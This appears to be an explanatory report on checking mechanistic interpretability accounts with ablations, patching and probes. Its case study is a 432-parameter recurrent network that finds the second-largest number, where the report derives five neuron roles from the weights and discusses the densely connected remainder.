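# Checking mechanistic accounts of small neural networks with ablations and probes, and the problem of densely connected neurons

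## What ablations and probes can say about an account of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until it performs well on its data, but nobody writes down the procedure those numbers carry out, so researchers try to reverse-engineer it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Two common ways of checking are ablation, which means removing a part and measuring what goes wrong, and probing, which means trying to read a quantity off the part's activity.

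### The parts of a small network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The network usually ends with a linear readout, a weighted sum of activations with no nonlinearity after it.

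Two neurons can compute the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. The difference neuron has weights +1 and −1, so it computes ReLU(a − b). The copy neuron has weights 0 and +1, so it outputs b. The readout adds the two activations. For a = 7 and b = 4, the activations are 3 and 4, and the output is 7. For a = 4 and b = 7, they are 0 and 7, and the output is also 7.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. Its hidden state h is the list of its neurons' activations, which it updates at each step: new h = ReLU(W·h + U·x + c), where x is the current item, W and U are tables of weights, and c holds the biases. Any information about earlier items that the network uses later must be stored in h. The first case in this report is a recurrent network with 432 parameters.

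### Three claims in one account

An account of a network describes the steps by which the network turns inputs into outputs and names the parts that carry them out. For the two-neuron network, the account might be that the difference neuron holds the amount by which a exceeds b, and the readout adds that amount to b. Together with an explanation of how the weights do this, the account contains three claims.

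- **Carrying:** the neuron's activation tracks a particular quantity, here the excess of a over b.
- **Use:** the network's output depends on that quantity being there.
- **Computation:** the weights produce the quantity, and pass it on, in the way described (+1 and −1 into a ReLU, then addition).

A neuron can carry a quantity that nothing downstream depends on, and a researcher can be right about what a neuron carries and whether it is used while being wrong about the arithmetic. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal reasoning in interpretability, matches claims to evidence using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The lowest rung is observed associations, the next is the effects of interventions, and the highest is counterfactual claims about a single case. The paper's worked example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in a layer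 predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there has an effect under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that the layer is the mechanism of refusal.

### Ablation, and why the replacement value matters

Nobody can take a neuron out of a network and leave nothing in its place, because the next layer still expects a number. Every ablation therefore substitutes some value, and there are four usual choices:

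- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over a set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** sets it to the value it takes on another input, drawn at random.
- **Optimal ablation** sets it to whichever constant does the least damage.

Li and Janson introduced the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They use gradient descent to find the constant that minimises the ablated network's expected loss, measured against the intact network's outputs. In all four methods, the substitute carries no information about the current input. Optimal ablation gives the smallest loss of the four because replacing an activation with a random value yields the average of the losses for many constants, and the best constant cannot do worse than that average.

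The choice of ablation method can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever h₁ + h₂ − 5.5 is above zero. On half of the inputs "yes" is correct and h₂ is 1; on the rest "no" is correct and h₂ is 0. The neuron h₁ is either 4.9 or 5.1, and which value it takes is unrelated to the correct answer. The intact network is always right. Zero ablation of h₁ leaves h₂ − 5.5, which is never above zero, so the network always answers "no" and accuracy falls to 50%. Mean ablation sets h₁ to 5.0, and accuracy stays at 100%. Accuracy also stays at 100% under resampling and under optimal ablation, since any constant between 4.5 and 5.5 works. An experimenter using zero ablation would report that half the inputs depend on h₁, while one using any of the other methods would report that none do. The neuron acts as a fixed offset. The network works only if h₁ is near 5, but it gets no information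 about the answer from h₁.

Mean ablation is not always safer than zero ablation. In the two-neuron network, zero ablation of the difference neuron gives outputs of 4 and 7 for the pairs (7, 4) and (4, 7), so the network is wrong only when a is larger, and by exactly a − b. Mean ablation sets the neuron to 1.5 and gives 5.5 and 8.5, both wrong. This neuron is often zero in normal use, and the errors from zero ablation are easy to interpret.

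Li and Janson separate two effects of an ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the part was supplying. Spoofing is the harm done by the substitute itself, which may make the network treat one input like another or leave it in a state it never encountered in training. They measured both in GPT-2 small, a language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. So for the median component on this task, most of the loss under zero ablation came from spoofing.

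The size of the problem varies between models. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention neurons in the language model Mistral 7B, which predicted the next token with 60% accuracy when intact. Accuracy fell to 48% when they replaced the neurons' values with zeros, to about 50% with means, and to between 18% and 27% with values from randomly generated inputs. In an image model, they found no significant difference between zeros and means.

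### Patching, and states that the network never meets

Patching replaces a part's activation on one input with its activation on another, to test whether the output shifts towards the one for the other input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is", saves some of the activations, and inserts them when the model runs on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, those activations are involved in how the model responds to the difference between the two prompts. The experiment gives no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

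Patching can test a more precise prediction than ablation can. In the two-neuron network, the difference neuron has the value 5 on the pair (9, 4). If we insert that value while the network processes (7, 4), the account predicts an output of exactly 4 + 5 = 9. An ablation that only lowered accuracy would be consistent with many other accounts.

Patching, like ablation, can put the network in an unnatural state, because activations vary together and the experimenter changes only some of them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose two activations, plotted against each other, always fall inside a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal value from a point at the circle's right edge with the vertical value from a point at its top gives a point r√2 from the centre, about 41% further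 out than any state that occurs naturally. The same thing can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, where the range of each activation doesn't depend on the value of the other.

An intervention that produces unnatural activations is often harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel the unnatural part of the change, the output is the same as it would be without that part. But Grant and colleagues describe a small circuit where such an intervention misleads. Three ReLU neurons feed a score, and a score above zero means class A. One of two neurons fires on each natural class-A input, none fires on natural class-B inputs, and the third neuron is silent on all natural inputs. They take the average difference between the two classes' activations and add it to each of two class-B inputs. Both flip to class A, as a researcher would hope. For one of them, though,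 the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third neuron, so the intervention produces the expected answer through a mechanism the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such dormant routes in four language models and tried to detect interventions that succeeded through them. The distance between the altered activations and the nearest natural ones was a poor indicator, and it did worse than chance on a task about gendered pronouns. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons working outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one search method's successes on a grammar task did. The 0.8% figure is only partly reassuring, because the detector was unreliable on routes in which each neuron stays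 within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal.

### Probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, plus a constant, fitted to predict some quantity y. The experimenter fits it on some inputs and tests it on others. The usual score is R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean). A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. A correlation probe is the correlation r between one neuron's activation and y. Its square equals the R² of the best straight-line fit, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variation in y unexplained. When y is a category, accuracy replaces R².

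A flexible probe with enough data may learn the task on its own, so a high score can come from the probe rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this with a control task. Their probes predicted parts of speech (45 categories) from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons did about as well on the real task (97.3%), but it could memorise far more and scored 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5.

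*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but criticizes these random control tasks because they look little like language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it one fixed label. A control also has to match the available shortcut. For activations taken from a sequence, the shortcut may be position, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns its random labels by position. This is a sensible precaution for recurrent networks too, where many quantities drift steadily over the sequence.

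Even a probe that passes its controls shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. In the two-neuron network, for example, if a and b are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a linear probe on the two activations predicts a + b with an R² of 0.8. The network neither computes nor needs this sum. But its activations are functions of the inputs, so much information about the inputs can be read from them whether or not any later step depends on it.

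Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found the same in networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of sentences in mixed tenses. A probe for tense scored 82.8% on one of the past-tense networks and 82.9% on its mixed-tense counterpart, where chance was 50%. Much of this information about tense came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors instead, the scores dropped to about 63% but were still nearly equal. In an artificial task, a probe could even detect a letter scattered at random through the strings. Probes detected such unneeded information less well in networks with fewer neurons, which is mildly encouraging for work on very small ones.

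A failed probe is also weak evidence. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. For example, two neurons might each be on half the time, independently of each other. Their activations fully determine whether they differ, but the best linear probe for this property has an R² of zero.

### When the two tests agree

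Probing can help show whether part of a network carries certain information, and ablation can help show whether the network uses that part, so it is natural to run both on the same part. Each of the four possible combinations of results has a straightforward interpretation, but that interpretation can be wrong.

| Probe for the quantity | Ablation of the part | Innocent reading | How it can mislead |
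|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Harm | The part carries the quantity and the network uses it | The part also carries something else, and the harm comes from losing that, or from an unnatural substitute value |
| Found | No harm | The quantity is a leftover that nothing depends on | The network does use it, but other neurons hold a copy or make up for the loss |
| Not found | Harm | The part does a different job from the one in the account | The quantity is there in a form that the probe cannot read, or the part only supplies an offset |
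| Not found | No harm | The part plays no role in this behaviour | Many neurons share the quantity, so that none shows it alone, or the test inputs never call for it |

Neurons duplicate or compensate for one another often enough to need a separate example, so a later section discusses a game-playing network where this happens. In transformers trained on brackets and digits, measurements show that probes and ablations can support different conclusions.

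The result in the top row of the table is necessary for agreement but not sufficient. In this report, a probe and an ablation agree when losing the quantity the probe finds in a part explains the effect of ablating that part. Zero ablation of the difference neuron meets this standard because the output is wrong only when a exceeds b, and is then too low by exactly a − b. If the ablation had caused equal errors on all pairs, it would still have done harm and the probe would still have succeeded, but the two would not have agreed.

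If a probe finds a quantity in a group of neurons, and ablating those neurons causes errors that vary with that quantity, the two results together are stronger evidence than either alone because the tests fail for different reasons. A probe can find a quantity that the network does not use, but removing such a quantity should not cause errors that vary with it. Ablation can also cause errors by disrupting the network in general, but there is no reason to expect those errors to vary with the particular quantity the probe found. Some doubt remains when two quantities are correlated on the tested inputs, since either might then explain the errors.

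Researchers also make background assumptions that they seldom spell out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, list three for studies that combine probes with ablation: the relevant information sits in single neurons or small groups, the ablation removes all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects that information and nothing else. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section setting out such assumptions. They chose the ten by hand, so this shows that the omission occurs in prominent work, but not how common it is. The assumption about location matters most for densely connected neurons, where it may be false.

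None of this tests the claim about computation. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron inside a larger network whose activation is always the excess of a over b. The weights might compute it directly, as ReLU(a − b). Or earlier layers might already have found the larger of the two numbers by some other means, and the neuron might subtract b from it, since max(a, b) − b always equals ReLU(a − b). A probe on that neuron gives the same score in both cases, and ablating or patching it has the same effect. Yet the first procedure uses the excess to find the maximum, while the second starts with the maximum and derives the excess from it.

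Telling them apart takes a different sort of evidence, such as tracing the weights into the neuron, intervening on the earlier layers, or building a replacement by hand from the account and testing whether it works. Tracing the weights is the most direct of these methods, but it is practical mainly when there are few weights. Sharkey and colleagues include hand-built replacements among the possible tests. They list validating descriptions as an open problem for the field, and they think researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

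## A 432-parameter recurrent network: the five neurons that can be read

*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research organisation, in January 2026, is a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, few enough to try tracing the weights by hand, and ARC released them as test cases. It argues that researchers who hope to understand networks completely have spent too little effort on slightly complex ones, compared with the effort spent on partly understanding enormously complex ones. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432, and ARC understands it only in part.

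### The task and the architecture

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and has to find the position of the second-largest. For the shorter list 5, 9, 7, the answer would be the third position. The hidden state h consists of 16 ReLU neurons, numbered from 0 to 15, which all start at zero. On reading a number x, the network updates them by the rule given earlier, but without biases:

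new h = ReLU(W·h + U·x).

After the tenth number, the network computes ten scores, V·h, one for each position, and outputs the position with the highest score. U contains 16 weights, one from the input to each neuron. W contains 16 × 16 = 256 weights, one from each neuron to each neuron, including itself. V contains 10 × 16 = 160 weights, one from each neuron to each score. Together, these are all 432 parameters.

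When the ten numbers come independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the network is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. ARC trained this network before it standardised its code. The collection includes others with the same architecture, and ARC expects at least one of them to be fairly similar but has not analysed it, so the findings below concern a single trained network.

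Each neuron is either active or silent at each step, and the network is linear across all inputs that produce the same pattern of active neurons. ARC explained a 10-parameter network by going through these linear pieces one at a time. The number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, which makes that approach infeasible for a network with 16 neurons and sequences of ten numbers, so ARC looked for neurons whose activations had a simple meaning.

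### Deriving what the five neurons hold

The first step is to rescale the neurons. Doubling all the weights into a neuron doubles its activation, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z), and halving all the weights out of it cancels the change. (The weight from a neuron to itself is both incoming and outgoing, so it stays the same.) Rescaling leaves the network's answers unchanged but makes the weights into some neurons much easier to recognise. For neurons 2, 4, 6, 7 and 1, ARC found that the important incoming weights are close to +1 or −1 and the rest are close to 0. Rounding these weights gives the following updates, where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i before the network reads x.

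| Neuron | New activation | What it holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ReLU(h₂ + h₄) | The largest number before the latest one |
| 4 | ReLU(x − h₂ − h₄) | How far the latest number exceeds all earlier ones, or 0 if it doesn't |
| 7 | ReLU(h₂ + h₄ − x) | The largest number so far, minus the latest |
| 6 | ReLU(h₂ − x) | The largest number when the second-to-last is ignored, minus the latest |
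| 1 | ReLU(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ − h₇ − x) | The largest number when the third-to-last is ignored, minus the latest |

In all of these maxima, 0 counts as one of the numbers, because the neurons start at 0 and can never go below it.

Neurons 2 and 4 depend only on each other and on the input, so we can analyze them first. Their activations always add up to M, the largest number so far. This is true at the start, when both activations and M are 0. If it is true before the network reads x, then neuron 2 becomes ReLU(M) = M and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(x − M) = max(x, M) − M. These add up to max(x, M), which is the new largest number, so the claim stays true at every step. Neuron 2 therefore holds the maximum from before the latest number arrived, and neuron 4 holds any increase due to that number.

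Neuron 7 subtracts x from the same sum, which gives ReLU(M − x) = max(M, x) − x. Neuron 6 uses neuron 2 alone, which is one step behind and so does not yet reflect the number just before x. The result is max(h₂, x) − x, where max(h₂, x) is a leave-one-out maximum, meaning the largest number when one position is ignored, in this case the second-to-last.

The calculation for neuron 1 is longer. Let y be the number just before x, and let L be the largest number up to y when the one just before y is ignored. Before the network reads x, neuron 6 holds L − y, neuron 7 holds M − y, and neurons 2 and 4 add up to M. The combination that neuron 1 receives is

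M + (L − y) − (M − y) = L.

M and y both cancel. Subtracting x and applying ReLU gives max(L, x) − x, another leave-one-out maximum with the latest number subtracted.

Leave-one-out maxima are useful here because leaving out the largest number in a list makes the second-largest the maximum. ARC built a network by hand with 22 neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. These quantities are therefore enough to solve the task almost always, but this doesn't show that the trained network, which has only 16 neurons, solves it the same way. The floor at zero also loses some information, because the second-largest number is negative on about 1.1% of random inputs, and a neuron that replaces it with 0 cannot hold its value.

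The derivation is exact for the rounded weights but only approximate for the trained ones, and rounding errors can build up. Suppose the weights into neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1. If a large number came first and only small ones followed, neuron 2 would lose 2% of its value at each step and end with about 83% (0.98⁹) of the number it should store. ARC did not work out how large the errors are in the real network, but notes that they matter more for the more complex neurons.

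### Running the neurons by hand, with and without neuron 2

The sequence 1, 3, 2 is enough to see the neurons at work. It is shorter than the network's usual ten numbers, but seven zeros in front of it would make no difference: with no biases, a network whose neurons are all at 0 stays there when it reads a 0. These are the activations after each number:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
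|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, when the network reads the 3, neuron 2 becomes 0 + 1 = 1 and neuron 4 becomes 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. These add up to 3, the new maximum. When it reads the 2, neuron 7 becomes 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, the gap between the largest number and the latest. Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, because it excludes the 3 and no other number is larger than 2.

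If we set neuron 2 to zero after every update and rerun the sequence, neuron 4 still goes through 1, 2 and 0, and neuron 6 stays at 0. But on the last number neuron 7 receives 0 + 2 − 2, so it ends at 0 instead of 1. We haven't changed neuron 7 or its incoming weights. Its value is wrong because it depends on the 1 that neuron 2 should have held after the second number.

The damage spreads if a fourth number, 1, comes next. In the intact network, neurons 4, 6, 7 and 1 then hold 0, 2, 2 and 1. With neuron 2 at zero, they hold 1, 0, 0 and 0, so all four are wrong. Neuron 4 responds to the 1 as it would to a new record, even though 3 came earlier, because only neuron 2 would have stored the old record.

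Zeroing neuron 2 throughout therefore removes both its direct contribution to the final scores and its input to other neurons along the way. If accuracy fell by 50 percentage points, the fall alone would not show how much was due to each. The effects of the lost input may also extend well beyond these five neurons. ARC calls the group an approximately isolated subcircuit, but this means only that the five receive little input from the other eleven. The other eleven may still receive a lot from them.

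One way to separate the two effects is to zero neuron 2 only after the tenth number. The other 15 neurons have already finished updating with the right inputs, so the network loses only neuron 2's direct contribution to the scores. Any extra harm from zeroing neuron 2 throughout must come from changes to the updates, including those of the neurons that depend on it. Replacing neuron 2's value with a constant, such as its mean, would also leave neuron 7 without a record of the old maximum.

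An ablation is more informative if we measure its effect on other neurons as well as on accuracy. In the intact network, neuron 1 ends at 1 on the sequence 1, 3, 2, 1, because it leaves out the 3 and subtracts the last 1 from the 2. With neuron 7 held at zero throughout, neuron 1 includes the 3 and ends at 3 − 1 = 2. The rounded weights imply that, on any input, zeroing neuron 7 never lowers neuron 1 and zeroing neuron 6 never raises it, a difference that a drop in accuracy would not reveal.

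### Why a correlation probe confuses neurons 6 and 7

Correlating activations with candidate quantities, without looking at the weights, may not distinguish neurons 6 and 7, because their activations are the same on about nine in ten random inputs. At the end of the sequence, neuron 7 holds the largest of the ten numbers minus the last number. Neuron 6 holds the same quantity, except that the ninth number is left out when finding the largest. The two therefore differ only when the ninth number is the largest of the ten and also positive. For random inputs, the probability of this is (1/10) × (1 − 1/1024), or just under one in ten.

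The two formulas have a calculated correlation of about 0.98 on standard normal inputs, so either one explains about 96% of the variation in the other. A researcher who tested neuron 6 only against neuron 7's formula could conclude that the formula was correct and attribute the small shortfall in the score to the rounded weights.

Much of the correlation also comes from the last number, which both neurons subtract and which varies more than the maximum of ten numbers does. The last number alone accounts for about 71% of the variation in neuron 7, so a probe could score quite well without using the other nine numbers.

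Yet neuron 1 depends on the small difference between neurons 6 and 7, which barely affects their correlation. Neuron 1 adds neuron 6 and subtracts neuron 7, so on most inputs the two cancel. They don't cancel when the second-to-last number read at that point is the largest so far, and the remainder is exactly the amount by which the maximum would fall if that number were removed. If neurons 6 and 7 held the same quantity, neuron 1 would become a copy of neuron 7.

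One well-chosen input is enough to tell the two neurons apart. On the sequence 1, 3, 2, for example, neuron 7 is at 1 and neuron 6 is at 0. Probing earlier in the sequence also helps. After t numbers, for t of 2 or more, the two neurons differ on a fraction (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)/t of random inputs, which is 37.5% after two numbers, 29% after three, and 10% after ten. They are therefore hardest to tell apart at the final step, where the network gives its answer and a probe might seem most natural.

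### The same checks in software

candle-mi, an open-source package for interpretability research written in the programming language Rust, includes probes and ablations for AlgZoo's recurrent networks. It is a small independent project and carries no weight as evidence about this network, but its code is a concrete example of how such checks work in practice.

The probe feeds random sequences to the network and records each neuron's activation only after the last number. It then correlates these activations with each reference quantity in a set, ignoring the sign, and labels the neuron with the best match. The labels are running maximum, running minimum, increase in the maximum, leave-one-out maximum, recent input and a comparison between two positions. If the best correlation is below 0.8, the label is "unknown". This threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation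 unexplained.

In candle-mi, the reference for "leave-one-out maximum" takes the largest of all the numbers, or 0 if they are all negative, and subtracts the last number. Despite the name, it leaves no position out. This is ARC's formula for neuron 7, and neurons 6 and 1 have no separate references. The package draws its test numbers uniformly from about −3 to 3, and on these the formulas for neurons 6 and 1 each correlate with the reference at about 0.99. If the trained neurons followed their formulas exactly, all three would get the same label. Neuron 2 would be labeled "running maximum", with a correlation of about 0.91. But "leave-one-out maximum" describes neuron 2 better than neuron 7, because at the final step neuron 2 holds the largest number with the last one left out. Only neuron 4 would get a label whose reference matches its formula and no other neuron's in the group.

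The threshold would not catch these mistakes. On uniform inputs the largest of ten numbers is nearly always close to 3, so neuron 7 varies mostly with the last number. The reference for "recent input" is the last number with negative values set to zero, and even this has a correlation of about 0.84 with neuron 7's formula. The list includes a better match, but without it neuron 7 would have passed the threshold as a neuron that tracks the latest input.

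For ablation, candle-mi sets one neuron at a time to zero, runs the network on a set of inputs and reports the change in accuracy. Its code resets the neuron to zero after every update, so other neurons lose its contribution, as neuron 7 did in the example above. The package then does the same for every pair of neurons (120 pairs in a 16-neuron network) and computes an interaction score for each, which is the change in accuracy from removing both neurons minus the sum of the changes from removing each alone.

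In a made-up example, removing neuron 2 lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points, removing neuron 7 lowers it by 40, and removing both lowers it by 65. The score is then −65 − (−60 − 40) = +35. candle-mi's comments describe a positive score as a ceiling effect, in which two neurons are independently important but accuracy has little further to fall. For neurons 2 and 7, the score could also be positive because neuron 7 depends on neuron 2. Removing neuron 2 already disrupts neuron 7, so removing neuron 7 as well may make little difference. The score can't distinguish these two cases, but the weights show whether one neuron depends on the other.

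The package's code and README give no probe labels or ablation scores for this network. The documentation of version 0.1.9 lists numerical checks on a 10-parameter recurrent network and a 176-parameter transformer. The README of version 0.1.14 adds the 432-parameter network to candle-mi's list of validated models but gives no findings about any neuron. The built-in test of the probe uses a toy network with two neurons and checks that each one gets a result, but not that the label is correct.

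### What each kind of evidence establishes

The evidence for what each of these five neurons carries, and how the network computes it, comes from the weights. It applies to every input, including rare ones that a random test set might miss. The weights also distinguish neuron 6 from neuron 7, since neuron 6 receives nothing from neuron 4. The derivation doesn't show how closely the trained neurons follow their formulas or how the network turns their activations into an answer. ARC's post gives the weights into these neurons but not the weights from them to the ten scores.

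A probe could answer the first of these questions. A researcher who has the formulas could compare each neuron with its own formula at all ten steps, instead of searching a list of labels. The shortfall from a perfect score would measure the error introduced by rounding the weights. Without the formulas, the probe shows only that neurons 1, 6 and 7 each hold something close to the maximum minus the latest number, and it misses the differences between them.

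Ablation helps answer the second question because it can show whether the network's accuracy depends on a neuron. Ablation alone cannot show whether the neuron matters because it affects the scores directly or because other neurons use its output. Here too, the derivation makes the test more precise by predicting particular numbers. If a researcher gives the real network seven zeros followed by 1, 3 and 2, with neuron 2 held at zero, neuron 7 should end near 0 instead of near 1. A clear departure from that prediction would count against the account even if accuracy fell as expected. ARC's post reports no probe or ablation results of this kind, but the account of these five neurons is convincing without them because it involves so few weights. Most of the other eleven neurons have too many sizeable connections for the same kind of derivation to work.

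## The same network: the eleven densely connected neurons

ARC stopped after five neurons for three reasons. Most of the other eleven have sizeable weights to and from many neurons. ARC could build a good network for the task by hand, but could not match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones. The rounding that made the first five neurons readable also introduces errors, which are more serious in more complex neurons.

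### Why the derivation needs an isolated subcircuit

A neuron's new activation is a weighted sum of old activations, so we can't interpret it until we know what its inputs represent. Among the first five neurons, we could start with neurons 2 and 4, which receive almost nothing from the rest of the network, and then interpret the other three, which build on them. The five formulas use 15 weights in total, and the other 70 weights into these neurons are close to zero.

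The remaining neurons have 187 incoming weights: 11 from the input, 55 from the first five neurons and 121 from the eleven themselves. ARC's post doesn't give how many are large, and "most of the remaining 11" allows for one or two simple neurons. But a densely connected group has no obvious neuron to interpret first. If A, B and C all feed one another, we need to understand B and C to interpret A, and we need to understand A to interpret either of them. We could still guess what all three hold and check that the guess stays true after every update, which is how the argument for neurons 2 and 4 worked. With eleven neurons, we might need eleven correct guesses before any check could succeed.

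The weights were also close to whole numbers, which helped. In neuron 1's sum, M + (L − y) − (M − y), this made the largest number M and the latest number y cancel, leaving the leave-one-out maximum L. If the weight from neuron 6 were instead 0.7 and the weight from neuron 7 were −1.2, the sum would be −0.2M + 0.7L + 0.5y. This quantity is well defined but has no simple meaning, and any neuron that used it would hold a still longer mixture.

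### The hand-built network and the rounding errors

ARC's 99%-accurate hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained network has 16, so their neurons can't correspond one to one. The trained network might compute only some of the ten leave-one-out maxima, spread several of them over shared neurons, or solve part of the task in another way.

There is also no general reason to expect a match. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) studied thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. Networks that performed equally well on the same task could solve it in very different ways internally.

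Rounding errors do the most damage in neurons that depend on small differences. Suppose neurons 6 and 7 should both hold 3 and cancel in neuron 1, but slightly inexact weights leave neuron 6 at 2.94. The remainder in neuron 1 is then −0.06. According to the formulas, that value means the second-to-last number is the largest so far and beats the runner-up by 0.06, so the error looks the same in neuron 1 as a real but narrow lead.

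Narrow leads are fairly common. In random sequences of ten numbers, the two largest are within 0.05 of each other about 7.5% of the time, and the trained network's total error rate is only 4.7%. If many of its mistakes occur when the lead is narrow, an account that ignores rounding errors leaves out much of what determines whether the network is right.

### A reader's formula for four neurons

Two readers posted analyses in the comments under ARC's article. The analyses are informal, unfinished and not peer reviewed, so their numbers are provisional.

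The first reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. He or she fitted a formula to what each one receives from the other neurons, before the network subtracts or adds the new number and applies ReLU:

received ≈ a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0).

Here M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is the number of steps since M appeared. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which may change with δ. The fit has an R² of 0.992, but about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

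For neurons 1, 6 and 7, this is the leave-one-out account in a different form. A leave-one-out maximum can take only two values. If the ignored number is the largest, the result is S (or 0 if S is negative), and otherwise it is M. ARC's formulas therefore predict what each neuron receives:

| Neuron | Largest number is the latest (δ = 0) | Largest came one step earlier (δ = 1) | Largest came before that |
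|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | M | M | M |
| 6 | S | M | M |
| 1 | M | S | M |

The coefficients for these three neurons should be close to 0 or 1, and switch at one value of δ or not at all. For example, after the sequence 1, 3, 2, we have M = 3, S = 2 and δ = 1. The activations of neurons 2, 4, 6 and 7 are 3, 0, 0 and 1, so neuron 7 receives 3 + 0 = 3, neuron 6 receives 3, and neuron 1 receives 3 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 2.

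The new result is for neuron 8, one of the eleven densely connected neurons. If the fit is right, neuron 8 also receives a mixture of the two largest numbers, in proportions that depend on when the largest arrived. But the comment gives a single R² for the whole fit, and the weights already explain the other three neurons, so the fit for neuron 8 could be noticeably worse than 0.992. The formula is also flexible, with two coefficients for every value of δ. Even a perfect fit would only describe what neuron 8 receives. The reader had "only a partial mechanistic understanding" of how the weights produce these coefficients, had not looked at ten of the other neurons, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

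### A pattern shared by many neurons

The other reader, Martin Keane, looked at the whole network. He found that almost every ablation greatly reduced accuracy, and concluded that the network uses all of its neurons. He then sorted them by their behaviour and recurrent weights into "comparators", "wave neurons" and "bridge neurons", with neurons 2, 4 and 9 as special cases.

Some of this agrees with the weights. Keane describes neuron 7 as a fairly pure comparison with the running maximum, which matches its formula. He also reports that all the comparators go silent when the largest number arrives after the second-largest. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 must do this, because each subtracts the new number from a maximum of earlier ones, and the largest number exceeds them all.

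When the largest number comes first, Keane finds a different pattern of silent comparators for each gap between it and the second-largest. We can check the first few gaps by setting all the other inputs to zero. If the second-largest comes one step after the largest, neuron 6 is silent and neurons 1 and 7 are active. If it comes two steps after, neuron 1 is silent and the other two are active. At gaps of three or more, all three are active, so any difference between gaps of three to nine steps must come from the eleven neurons. These could include a separate silent neuron for each of the seven gaps, like neurons 6 and 1 for the first two, but three neurons could be enough, because three neurons that are each on or off have eight combined patterns. Using combinations could explain how this network needs only 16 neurons when the hand-built one has 22, though nobody has shown that it does.

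In later comments, Keane describes how the network might turn such information into a position. He reports that the hidden state follows a spiral as the sequence goes on, so its direction changes steadily, and that the readout converts this direction into scores for the ten positions. Swapping the largest and second-largest numbers changes the right answer but not the main spiral. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, distinguishes the two orders. Both patterns lie largely in the same few dimensions.

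To estimate how many dimensions matter, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step. Once these are fixed, every step is linear, so he multiplied the steps together into a single matrix. When the largest number came first, three combinations of activations accounted for 94–98% of the variation in the scores. When the second-largest came first, one combination accounted for 87–93%.

Keane found the patterns easier to see after setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero, which also raised the network's accuracy from 95.3% to 100%. The network's mistakes therefore depend on the eight smaller inputs. Keane's combined table of weights also uses only the two largest inputs. An account of this simplified case may well describe the main mechanism, but it can't explain why the network sometimes fails.

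### Why equal damage does not reveal different roles

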